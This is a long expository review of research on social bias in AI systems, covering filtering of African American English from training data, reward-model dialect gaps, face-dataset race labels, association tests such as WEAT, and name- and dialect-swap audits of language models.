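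Filters are part of the reason. To keep out obscene material, the makers of C4 removed pages that contained words on a block list. This cut the collection from about 395 million documents to 365 million, and the number classified as AAE from 447,032 to 280,604. So the block list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of the AAE ones. Sentences without "is" or "are", such as "he running", had been the most frequently detected AAE feature, but they were much rarer in the AAE that was left.

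Many developers now filter training data with models that score documents for language, toxicity or quality. Deas and colleagues tested 16 such filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English.

The classifier behind these numbers makes many mistakes. Three native AAE speakers with training in linguistics checked a sample from C4. They found features of AAE in 45% of the documents that the classifier rated 50–60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it rated 90% or more. Many of the others were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Real AAE may therefore be even scarcer than estimated. But the test of 16 filters used documents that the same classifier had rated at 80% or more, so some of the filters may have correctly removed junk.

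In a second test, Deas and colleagues ran the filters on AAE from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversation than song lyrics or tweets. This suggests that filters could often keep everyday AAE if it were on the web, but such transcripts are rare online, so the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

The AAE that remains in C4 is a poor sample of how people talk. At least 12% of the AAE documents shared substantial runs of words with hip hop lyrics. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts with recognisable AAE features were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies, including one that urged its followers to "ball out" by clicking on a link. The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but that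 figure deserves little weight because they agreed with one another on this question no more than they would have by chance.

### Raters and reward models

Preference tuning can also disadvantage AAE through the reward model, a second model that learns to score answers as raters would. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated the prompts and answers into AAE using grammar and spelling rules, then checked how often each model still scored the better answer higher.

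All 17 reward models did worse in African American English (AAE) than in mainstream English, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. When it was written in mainstream English, one model scored a refusal above an answer that gave the number. When it was reworded as "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model scored the answer with the number higher. When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 models also scored a mainstream English answer above the same answer in AAE.

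The translations are the weak point because AAE speakers had earlier rated the spelling rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The reward models may have done worse partly because nobody would write such text. Mire and colleagues also scored pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. Six models scored the mainstream English version higher, nine scored the AAE version higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts came without prompts, which weakens the test, but the results still make it hard to claim that reward models generally score AAE lower. A low score for a sentence is also not in itself a judgement of the person who wrote it.

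None of this evidence comes from observing the raters themselves. AAE is rare in preference data, and Mire and colleagues call that a "plausible, if partial" explanation for the drop in accuracy. Raters who don't speak AAE may also find it rude and mark it down, as annotators have done when labelling tweets as offensive. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving raters the same answer in both varieties and seeing which they prefer.

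### Labels from a fixed list

People who label pictures usually have to choose from a list of categories that someone else wrote. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases used in research on facial analysis. In 33 of them, each picture had a gender label, and in 15 of those it also had a race label. The documentation explained where the categories came from, or how they were applied, for only 4 of the 33 sets of gender labels and 6 of the 15 sets of race labels.

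Some of the lists are strange. One database had two races, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". Another had the labels "male" and "attractive woman", but none for other women or for attractive men. The makers of a third, MORPH, built it from public records and found 33 people whose race differed between records. They settled some cases by majority and some by looking at the photographs, and labeled the rest "Other".

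Labels can be good even without documentation, so a more direct test is whether the same label has the same meaning in different datasets. Khan and Fu (2021) ran this test in *One Label, One Billion Faces*. They trained one classifier on each of four datasets that sort faces into Black, white, East Asian and South Asian. They reasoned that a classifier learns the unwritten rules its labellers followed, so comparing the classifiers would amount to comparing those rules.

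Each classifier's accuracy fell by 5% to 20% when it was tested on the other three datasets instead of its own. To check whether this was only because the datasets contained different faces, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. In three of the four datasets, these classifiers agreed with one another more than the four original ones did, despite being trained on far fewer pictures. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules. This is likely but not certain, because the thirds of a dataset also share a source and a style of photograph.

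The classifiers' average agreement, again measured by a form of kappa, was highest for faces labelled Black (0.78), followed by East Asian (0.73), South Asian (0.65) and white (0.62). They were most likely to agree that a person was white if the person was blond. Khan and Fu then collected faces from eight ethnic groups, two for each racial category.

| Ethnic group | Category by geography | Faces | Agreement (kappa) |
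|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | East Asian | 34 | 0.96 |
| Filipino | East Asian | 32 | 0.47 |
| Icelandic | White | 27 | 0.94 |
| Sardinian | White | 36 | 0.49 |
| Gambian | Black | 46 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopian | Black | 49 | 0.58 |
| Bengali | South Asian | 47 | 0.70 |
| Balochi | South Asian | 27 | 0.35 |

In every category the classifiers agreed much more about one group than about the other. Khan and Fu interpret this as evidence of stereotypes, in that the datasets encode a typical look for each race that some people don't fit. The samples are small, and some of the confusion may come from the list of races, which has no Middle Eastern category and so no good label for many faces from western South Asia. The two African groups are the most informative. Agreement was highest of all for faces labelled Black but dropped sharply for Ethiopians, so the datasets probably contain a narrow range of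 Black faces. A fairness audit that relied on these datasets could pass a system that works badly for Ethiopians.

### Sexual orientation and the dating profile

Researchers can easily mistake how people present themselves for their biology, as a well-known dispute shows. In a 2018 paper, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained a classifier on photographs of white Americans from dating sites. Given randomly chosen pictures of one gay man and one straight man, the classifier identified the gay man 81% of the time. The figure for women was 71%. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

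Wang and Kosinski said the result gave "strong support" to the prenatal hormone theory, as The Conversation reported. This theory holds that hormone levels in the womb influence both sexual orientation and the face, giving gay men more feminine features and lesbians more masculine ones. Their best evidence was that the outline of the face, which people can't easily groom, predicted orientation fairly well on its own (75% for men and 63% for women on the same ranking measure). This reasoning is essentialist because it treats hormones as an inner nature that shapes both orientation and appearance.

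But people choose their dating photographs to attract particular partners. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell pointed out that the average straight woman in the data seemed to wear more make-up than the average lesbian, and that the average straight man was less likely to wear glasses and more likely to have visible facial hair than the average gay man. They surveyed people about grooming and habits, and eight yes-or-no questions were enough to rank women correctly 70% of the time, almost as well as the classifier did from a single photograph. They also answered the argument about outlines by noting that a camera held low makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, so a habit of taking selfies from a certain angle could look like a difference in bone structure.

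*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) repeated the work with 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. The main classifier reached 68% accuracy for men and 77% for women. Another classifier, given pictures so blurred that they showed little more than the main colours of the face and its immediate background, still reached 63% and 72%. Such pictures can't show the shape of a jaw, so much of the signal evidently came from something else, perhaps lighting, make-up or the choice of setting.

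Some of Leuner's other results went against the critics. Head angle did not correlate with sexual orientation, and the classifiers still worked after Leuner controlled for glasses and facial hair. When the critics photographed themselves in "gay" and "straight" styles, the predictions didn't change, though a few portraits of three people are weak evidence. Leuner leaves open how much of the signal comes from face shape and how much from grooming and lifestyle. Photographs taken with one camera, in one pose and without make-up would test the hormone theory better than any number of dating-profile photos.

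High accuracy on a test with equal numbers of gay and straight people is also weak evidence that a classifier would work well on the public, where gay people are a minority. Suppose 5% of people are gay and a classifier correctly classifies 80% of each group. Among 1,000 people, it will flag as gay 40 people who are gay and 190 who are straight. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (2018), Andrew Gelman, Greggor Mattson and Daniel Simpson raise this problem and object more broadly to studies that remove a social phenomenon from its context in order to measure it precisely.

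### How 70% becomes 100%

Training that rewards only accuracy can encourage the kind of amplification that turned 90% "she" into 100%. Suppose that 70% of the people pictured in kitchens are women, and that a model has to label the gender of people in kitchens who aren't clearly visible. If it always picks the likelier answer, it labels them all women and is right 70% of the time. If it labelled a random 70% of them women and the rest men, it would reproduce the proportions in the data but be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

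This is an amplification of 30 percentage points relative to the training data. If women were only 60% of the people in real kitchens, the amplification relative to real kitchens would be 40 points.

A model overpredicts women in kitchens less when the person is easy to see. If 70% of kitchen pictures show women, a model that can identify the gender in 80% of the pictures, and predicts "woman" based on the kitchen in the other 20%, will predict "woman" 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76% of the time.

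*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) made this problem famous. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training pictures but only 16% in the model's predictions, so women's share rose from 67% to 84%. (The paper's summary gives 33% and 68%, which are the gaps between women's and men's shares.) By the same arithmetic as in the kitchen example, the model must have guessed gender from the activity in about half of the cooking pictures. Cooking was an unusually bad case. The average amplification across all activities was 5 points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. Image models in 2017 were also much cruder than today's, so the result is more useful for demonstrating the mechanism than for estimating how much current systems exaggerate.

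### From a pattern in the data to an output

Finding matching patterns in a model's training data and output doesn't prove that the data caused the pattern in the output. Girrbach and colleagues come closest to connecting the two. For more than two thousand words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated how often pictures captioned with the word in a training collection showed women rather than men. They then measured how strongly CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, linked each word with women after training on that collection. A linear fit accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on which pictures they used to test CLIP. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had trained on parts of a larger but similar collection, the figure was about 64%.

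This is strong evidence that the content of the data matters, but it doesn't mean that about two thirds of the bias came from the captions they counted. A model could link "nurse" with women because of the pictures captioned "nurse", or because "nurse" often appears alongside other words that go with women, and either would produce much the same correlation. Girrbach and colleagues think that indirect links of this kind, along with amplification by the model, may account for some of the remaining variation. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with pictures of people who weren't white.

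To prove that the data cause a stereotype, someone would have to change the data and retrain the model. A researcher could balance the women and men in pictures captioned "nurse", change nothing else, train a new CLIP from scratch and see whether it linked nurses with women less strongly. Each test requires a full training run, and outsiders can't run one on a commercial model whose data are secret.

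## Tests of the associations inside models

Outsiders who can't see a company's training data can still test what a model learned from it. They often measure how strongly the model links a group, such as women, with an attribute, such as family life, without asking for an opinion about the group. Most of these tests are based on one that psychologists designed for people.

In the Implicit Association Test, a person sorts words as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, men's names share a key with career words, and women's names share the other key with family words. In another round, the pairings are reversed. People tend to be slower when the pairings go against a stereotype, and psychologists use the delay to measure how strongly a person associates men with careers and women with families. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*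 (2026) notes that the results correlate only weakly with the opinions people state.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction times with distances between embeddings. Their test compares two sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. The score for a single word w is

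s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B,

where cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. A positive score means that the word lies closer to A than to B. Suppose that A contains male words such as "he" and "man", that B contains female words, and that the similarities are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Word | Mean similarity to male words | Mean similarity to female words | Score |
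|---|---|---|---|
| programmer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| engineer | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| librarian | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

The average score is 0.20 for programmer and engineer and −0.20 for nurse and librarian, a gap of 0.40. To get the effect size, one divides the gap by the standard deviation of all the scores:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together.

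Here the standard deviation is about 0.25, so the effect size is about 1.6.

A permutation test then checks whether the gap could be due to chance. It divides the four jobs into two pairs in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the original. There are six ways, and only the original one gives a gap of 0.40, so the p-value is 1/6, too high to rule out chance. Real tests use more words, such as sixteen, which can be divided into two sets of eight in 12,870 ways.

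### Results from web text

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, an existing set of word embeddings built from 840 billion tokens of web text. Women's names lay closer to family words and men's names to career words, with an effect size of 1.81. Compared with male words, female words lay closer to the arts than to mathematics (1.06) or science (1.24). Names typical of white Americans lay closer to pleasant words than names typical of Black Americans did. A crude program that rated film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words would therefore score a sentence lower if a Black-sounding name replaced a white-sounding one.

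GloVe gives each word one fixed embedding regardless of the sentence, so these results are now mainly of historical interest, but one still matters for interpreting newer tests. Caliskan and colleagues scored the names of 50 occupations by how strongly the embeddings associated them with women. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of each occupation in American labour statistics. Scores for first names that both sexes use, such as Taylor and Casey, had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of people with each name who were women.

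So the embeddings held fairly accurate information about the share of women in each occupation. They could still have exaggerated the differences between occupations, because a correlation doesn't change if all the differences grow in proportion. If a model doubled every occupation's distance from an even split, turning 60% women into 70% and 30% into 10%, the correlation would still be 0.90.

### Limits of the effect size

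The effect size has a similar weakness, because it measures how cleanly the two sets of words separate, not how strong the link is. If every score in the table above were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink as well and the effect size would still be 1.6. The result of 1.81 for careers and families is near the maximum of 2, so the names separated almost perfectly, but the distances could have been small. This result is also not comparable with the 0.72 that psychologists found when people took the same test, because the human figure describes variation among people rather than among words.

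Ethayarajh and colleagues proved mathematically in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias, according to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024). *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the score mixes explicit and implicit bias. Text reflects people's considered opinions as well as their unthinking habits, and an embedding learns from both, so a high score doesn't show that the bias in the text was unconscious.

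A test can also miss a stereotype if it measures only whether attributes are positive or negative. Americans rate nurses and doctors as about equally warm and equally competent, but when asked to describe them freely, they mostly use words about warmth for nurses and competence for doctors. In *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) looked for this pattern in GPT-3.5 by asking it to list the traits society associates with many groups. The warmth or coldness of a group's traits accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how many of those traits concerned warmth at all.

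The traits the model listed for women concerned warmth more often than those it listed for men, but they were not significantly warmer. This example is weak because the difference in how warm the traits were only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The pattern was clearer for Christians and Hindus. Their traits were equally warm on average, but those listed for Christians concerned warmth much more often. A test that checked only whether a group was closer to "friendly" or "unfriendly" would have missed these differences.

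### Direct questions and word associations

In a language model, a word's embedding changes with the sentence around it, so researchers who use Caliskan and colleagues' test have to put each word into a template sentence. They also need access to the embeddings, which companies often don't provide. Bai, Wang and colleagues avoided both problems in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025) by asking models for associations in an ordinary prompt.

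The researchers first gave GPT-4 some existing tests of bias, which ask fairly direct questions. When a question mentioned a Black and a white unemployed person and asked who hadn't worked hard enough to keep their job, GPT-4 answered that there wasn't enough information to tell. It gave the right answer to 98% of such questions. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements like "women are bad at managing people".

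The new test gives the model a list of words and tells it to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that are about family) + (share of Ben's words that are about careers) − 1.

The score is 1 if the model gives Julia all the family words and Ben all the career words, 0 if there is no pattern, and −1 if the pattern is fully reversed. In one example, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven it assigned to "girl" were in the humanities, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were in science or mathematics, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another example, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

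Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found stereotyped associations for 19 of them. The larger models tended to have stronger associations. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same gap between direct and indirect tests in other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. One would expect preference tuning to produce such a gap.

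The strongest racial result is the hardest to interpret because "black" and "white" are also colours. English has used black for evil and mourning for centuries, so a model could pair "agony" with "black" without any link to Black people. When Bai and colleagues used family names instead, the bias was smaller. This suggests that the colour meanings explain part of the result, but the names, such as Johnson and Miller, are weak signals of race.

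The test also forces a choice, so a model that leans only slightly towards "Julia" for family words can still write "Julia" after every one of them. Similarly, a model that always picks the likelier pronoun will use it 100% of the time even when it is only 90% likely. A score of 1 therefore shows a consistent lean, but the lean could be small. All eight models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old.

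### GPT-4 on a scale of essentialism

Few of these tests measure essentialism, because a link between women and family doesn't include an explanation for the link. Students at Kennesaw State University came closer in *Using Cognitive Psychology to Probe AI Social Bias*, a small project presented as an abstract. They gave GPT-4 a psychological questionnaire that measures belief in the naturalness and cohesiveness of social groups, dimensions much like the two that Haslam and colleagues found.

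The students compared 150 answers from GPT-4 with those of 161 Americans. GPT-4 scored lower than the Americans on race, nationality and social class, but much higher on religion, for both naturalness and cohesiveness. The students also tested gender, but give no result for it in their summary of the key findings.

The low score for race is expected from a model trained to answer direct questions about race carefully, and it gives little information about how the model would describe Black characters in a story. The score for religion is more surprising. Developers may have focused less on religion, but the study does not test that explanation. All 150 answers come from GPT-4, so they show how consistently that model responds but not how models in general do.

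### Counting reasoning tokens

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can measure the length of those steps somewhat like a person's reaction time. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) counted the tokens in those steps. Each prompt listed names and attribute words and then stated a rule, such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family", or the reverse. The model then had to classify one name. In the paper's illustration, the model uses 64 tokens to classify "Steve" under the stereotypical rule and 192 under the reverse. The two rules are equally simple, so a model with no relevant associations should need about the same number of tokens for each.

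Lee and Lai ran ten tests on five models. Four of the models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) used significantly more tokens under the counter-stereotypical rule in all three gender tests and in two of the three race tests. For o3-mini, the average difference was 53%.

The fifth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed the opposite pattern in every race and gender test, using more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. It behaved like the other models when the rule concerned flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, or young and old people.

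Lee and Lai think safety training is the likely cause of the reversal. Claude discussed bias in its reasoning far more than the other models did, and it named the Implicit Association Test in 16% of cases. But it named the test mostly under the counter-stereotypical rule, where it used fewer tokens, so recognising the test can't by itself explain the reversal.

The refusals may be more informative than the token counts. Almost all of them came from the race tests, and Lee and Lai left them out of the main analysis. For o3-mini, 85% of refusals came under the rule that paired Black people with pleasant words and white people with unpleasant ones, while 84% of Claude's came under the rule that paired Black people with unpleasant words. So o3-mini was more willing to follow an instruction that insulted Black people than one that insulted white people, which could matter to users.

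A less worrying possibility is that a model uses extra tokens to double-check an odd instruction, as a person might if told to file flowers under "unpleasant". It would need to know the usual association to do this, but not be inclined to act on it. The written steps may also be a poor record of how a model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which removing half of the steps barely reduced performance.

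### Sex characteristics and gender minorities

Most association tests divide people into men and women, as do the gender classifiers that Keyes criticised. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) examined how 16 language models represent gender itself. The models tended to represent gender as two categories tied to biological sex, and to neglect terms outside those categories or associate them with illness. The link between gender and sex was stronger in larger models.

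Linking women with female sex characteristics is closer to essentialism than linking women with family is, because it concerns what makes someone a woman. But most women do have female sex characteristics, so any model that predicts text well should learn some connection. The connection causes errors when a system treats it as a rule. For example, a medical chatbot that infers a patient's anatomy from the word "man" could fail to mention cervical screening to a transgender man who needs it.

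*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025) uses the Stereotype Content Model, a theory that people judge groups mainly by warmth and competence. When answering survey questions about how society sees various groups, both people and models gave more negative stereotypes of sexual and gender minorities. Because these answers could reflect only knowledge of other people's prejudices, Ostrow and Lopez also had models write creative text without asking about social attitudes. The models portrayed these minorities stereotypically in this text too.

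By contrast, Bai and colleagues found that the models they tested associated gay people with positive words and favoured gay candidates in decisions. The two results are compatible, since a model can favour a gay job applicant and still write gay characters as clichés, but they make it hard to give a model a single score for bias against gay people.

### Stereotypes about inkblots

Models may also generate stereotypes about group differences that don't exist. In AI research, a "hallucination" usually means a false statement that a model outputs as fact. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, extend the term to stereotypes. They count a stereotype as hallucinated if it neither exaggerates a real tendency nor matches any actual difference between the groups.

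If 12% of women and 8% of men see a flower in an inkblot, a prediction of 30% of women and 5% of men exaggerates a real difference. If women and men see flowers equally often, a prediction that women will see flowers and men will see machines is a hallucinated stereotype.

Zhao and colleagues used four inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art, which have no agreed meaning that a model could have learned. Some participants named three objects, three concepts and a feeling that an image brought to mind. Others predicted what men or women would say. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B did both tasks, answering the first in the role of a man or a woman. The researchers then asked each model to guess, from the words alone, whether a set of answers belonged to a man or a woman. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, where 50% is chance.

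| Source of the answers | Own interpretations, judged by GPT-4o mini / Llama | Predictions about men and women, judged by GPT-4o mini / Llama |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54 / 49 | 75 / 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51 / 51 | 85 / 71 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 60 / 56 | 90 / 80 |

Men's and women's actual answers were almost indistinguishable, but people predicted that they would differ, and the models predicted an even larger difference. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns for political party, personality and other divisions, but did not test race.

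They conclude that people exaggerate while models hallucinate. The gender figures support only part of this, because if men's and women's own answers hardly differed, people had little real difference to exaggerate either. Maps of the answers' meanings give better evidence for the distinction, since people's predictions stayed close to what people actually saw, while GPT-4o mini's often fell in separate clusters. Both models are small, and both also served as judges, so a shared idea of what men and women would say could have inflated the models' figures.

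### Fact, knowledge or disposition

Finding that a model links "nurse" with "woman" doesn't show why it does. The model may have learned that most nurses are women, which is true. It may have learned that people expect nurses to be women, which it needs to know to explain an old joke or recognise a sexist advertisement. Or it may be disposed to treat a nurse as a woman whatever else it has read about that nurse, and only this disposition would make it stereotype individuals.

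Embeddings closely match labour statistics, which suggests that many gender associations partly reflect facts. Facts can't explain a link between Black people and unpleasant words, since "agony" is not a measurable property of a race. That link could still reflect only knowledge that the prejudice exists. Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want a model without such associations, because it might be unable to detect stereotypes.

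An embedding, like a statistic, doesn't record the causes of an association, so none of these tests can establish that a model represents the association as natural. For the same reason, developers who remove a gender direction from embeddings change associations without changing any explanation of them.

One way to test whether a model applies a stereotype, rather than having only learned the statistics behind it, is to give the model information that should override the association. A researcher could describe a nurse, mention in passing that he has a beard, and ask for a summary several pages later. If the summary switches from "he" to "she", the model is applying the stereotype against the evidence.

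### Whether the scores predict decisions

Bai and colleagues tested for a disposition more directly by giving the eight models decisions to make. In one task, a model wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple running workshops on weddings and management, and then suggested who should lead each workshop. GPT-4 tended to give Julia the weddings. When it had to assign a secretarial job and an executive job to a Black candidate and a white candidate, it was more likely to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. Across the models, decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word associations. On average the decisions went against the disadvantaged group, but the models preferred gay candidates.

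GPT-4 was less biased when it evaluated one person at a time. It answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether a female student should study science, compared with 100% for the humanities. This matters because some systems score each applicant separately, while others rank applicants against one another.

Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do the association and decision tasks in a single prompt so they could link its associations with its decisions. For each one-point rise in the association score, the odds of a biased decision were 2.68 times as high. If the chance of a biased decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1.

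That is a substantial effect, but the design probably inflates it. GPT-4 had just written "Julia" after "wedding" when it chose who should lead the wedding workshop, and language models tend to stay consistent with earlier text. The decisions also closely mirrored the word lists, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the decisions unrealistic. Running the tasks in separate conversations would remove the first problem, but there would then be no natural way to pair each association score with a decision, which is why they combined the tasks.

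The association test is less useful for comparing models. Larger models had stronger word associations, but their decisions were generally no more biased. An employer who chose the model with the lowest association score would therefore not reliably get the one with the fairest decisions.

Embeddings are an even weaker guide to a model's decisions. Bai and colleagues found that they predicted GPT-4's decisions less well than its word associations did, although the embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model because GPT-4's own were unavailable. The preprint of their study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), cites a 2021 paper by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues titled *Intrinsic bias metrics do not correlate with application bias*. Psychologists have also had mixed results using people's association scores to predict behaviour.

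An association test helps an auditor choose what to investigate. If a model strongly links men with management, the auditor has a reason to check how it treats women who apply for management jobs. To find out whether it treats them worse, the auditor has to test the model's decisions about applicants.

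## Experiments that change only the cue to a person's identity

The most direct test for bias in a model's decisions compares its outputs for two inputs that are identical except for one identity cue, such as a stated race, a name or a dialect. If the outputs differ consistently, the cue must be responsible, because nothing else changed. Economists used this method on human employers before anyone tried it on language models. They sent out matching résumés, and the ones with white-sounding names got more replies.

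The usual measure is the average difference within pairs. Suppose a model classifies 100 applicants as employable or not, once under white names and once under Black names. If it classifies 64 as employable under the white names and 60 under the Black names, the gap is −4 percentage points.

The difference has to be consistent because models often change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) had Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, decide repeatedly whether patients needed strong opioids. The model changed its decision in 17.9% of pairs when the two prompts were identical, and in 19.3% when the patient's race or sex differed. An auditor who reported only the second figure would have mistaken the model's ordinary variation for bias.

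In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) had five models explain decisions about pairs of people who differed only in a cue such as a name. The two explanations differed in length by 30 words on average. This average ignores the direction of the difference, so it would be above zero even if neither group got longer explanations overall. Comparing two white men's names in the same way would show how much of the 30 words is ordinary variation. In a separate analysis of direction, Veldanda found no single pattern of disadvantage.

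Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to switching a person's sex also applies to these experiments, so the results show the effect of a cue, which may signal more than race or gender.

### Small effects of names

Social scientists increasingly use language models to annotate texts, for example by labelling them as angry or professional. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested whether identity cues change the labels. Nineteen models from nine companies made more than four million judgements in two experiments, one on names and one on dialect.

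For the names experiment, Törnberg wrote 211 short self-introductions and asked 39 yes-or-no questions about the speaker, such as whether they were intelligent, lazy or a leader. In one text, the speaker enjoys quiet moments at home and is happy with routine. Each text appeared under a white name and under a Black, Arab, Asian or Hispanic one, with 40 names for each group.

Most of the gaps were small. Of the 2,964 tests, covering 19 models, 39 questions and four minority groups, only 116 (about 4%) were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But the gaps often went in the same direction across models. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, by 1.2 percentage points on average, and 18 rated people with Hispanic names as more likely to be poor, by 2.2 points. For Asian names, 17 models gave higher ratings for intelligence (4.3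 points) and 17 gave lower ratings for leadership (3.2 points). This matches the stereotype that Asian employees are clever but unsuited to leading others, which American researchers call the "bamboo ceiling".

Agreement among 18 of the 19 models is weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be. Eight of the 19 came from OpenAI, and all 19 received the same names and texts, so an oddity in the names could have pushed them all in the same direction. Törnberg also compared all four minority groups with the same 40 white names. The models rated every minority group as less self-disciplined, by between 2.6 points (Arab) and 6.0 points (Black). This could be a penalty for minority names, as Törnberg thinks, or some of the white names may happen to suggest discipline.

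Young and Matthews found a clear case in which a single name produced most of an apparent group difference. When Gemma was given only names, it rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Almost all of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two white men's names. The difference nearly vanished when the other groups were compared with Todd Walsh, the second name. An oddity in the white names is a less convincing explanation for the 6-point gap in self-discipline for Black names, because that gap is about twice as large as the other gaps and was significant in seven models.

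Some of Törnberg's results go against familiar stereotypes. Of the 19 models, 18 rated people with Arab names as less angry than people with white names, and all 19 rated people with Asian names as less self-disciplined.

The names carry information about more than race. Törnberg chose names whose embeddings were much closer to phrases such as "Black American woman" than to the phrases for other groups. The Black women's names include Shaniqua and Tamika but also Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest someone elderly, and the Arab names include Arlene and Rajesh. Veldanda notes that names also suggest social class. Many people have less distinctive names than these, so the average effect on real people is probably smaller.

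By design, the texts also contain almost nothing relevant to the questions. If a text describes a stranger as fond of routine, a model has little information except the name to use in predicting whether that person is intelligent. The name might affect the answer less in a full résumé, which contains better evidence.

### Large effects of dialect

Hofmann and colleagues (2024) introduced the dialect test for language models. They adapted it from sociolinguistics, where listeners hear recordings in different dialects and say what they think of the speakers. In the version for models, the prompt is a sentence like "A person who says … is", with a tweet in African American English (AAE) or mainstream English in the gap. The researchers then compare how likely the model is to continue with a word such as "lazy". The score for a word is the average, over many pairs of tweets, of

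log [P(word | AAE tweet) / P(word | mainstream tweet)].

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the AAE tweet and 0.2% after the mainstream one, the score for that pair is log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means dialect makes no difference.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports that models linked African American English with negative words such as "dirty" and "lazy", and that neither larger models nor training on human feedback solved the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) notes that the same models were fairly positive about African Americans when the prompt named the group.

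Törnberg's second experiment shows that dialect can matter much more than a name. It used 15 self-introductions and 20 confrontational messages, each written in both dialects. The table compares its results with those for Black names. It gives the average gaps in percentage points, with the number of models whose gap was in the same direction in brackets.

| Judgement | Black name instead of white name | AAE instead of mainstream English |
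|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.9 (15 of 19) | −77.4 (19 of 19) |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 (15 of 19) | −68.8 (19 of 19) |
| Hireable | +3.1 (19 of 19) | −30.5 (19 of 19) |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 (18 of 19) | −14.8 (16 of 19) |

The models also rated the AAE messages as angrier (by 15.3 points) and more toxic (by 9.1), and 16 of the 19 rated AAE speakers as less intelligent. Llama 4 Maverick was the most extreme. It linked the speaker with prison for 22% of the AAE texts and none of the mainstream English texts, and with drug use for 27% of the AAE texts and 0.4% of the mainstream English ones.

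Some of these gaps are clearer evidence of stereotyping than others. Many employers would consider "ain't" unprofessional whoever wrote it, so a model that rates it lower partly reflects a real, though arguably unfair, convention. No such convention connects a speaker's grammar with prison or drugs, so those answers are clearly stereotyping.

Dialect can also suggest class, region and informality as well as race. Törnberg's experiment has no comparison with equally informal English from white speakers, so it can't show how much of the penalty is racial. A Black applicant who writes in mainstream English would not face the penalty.

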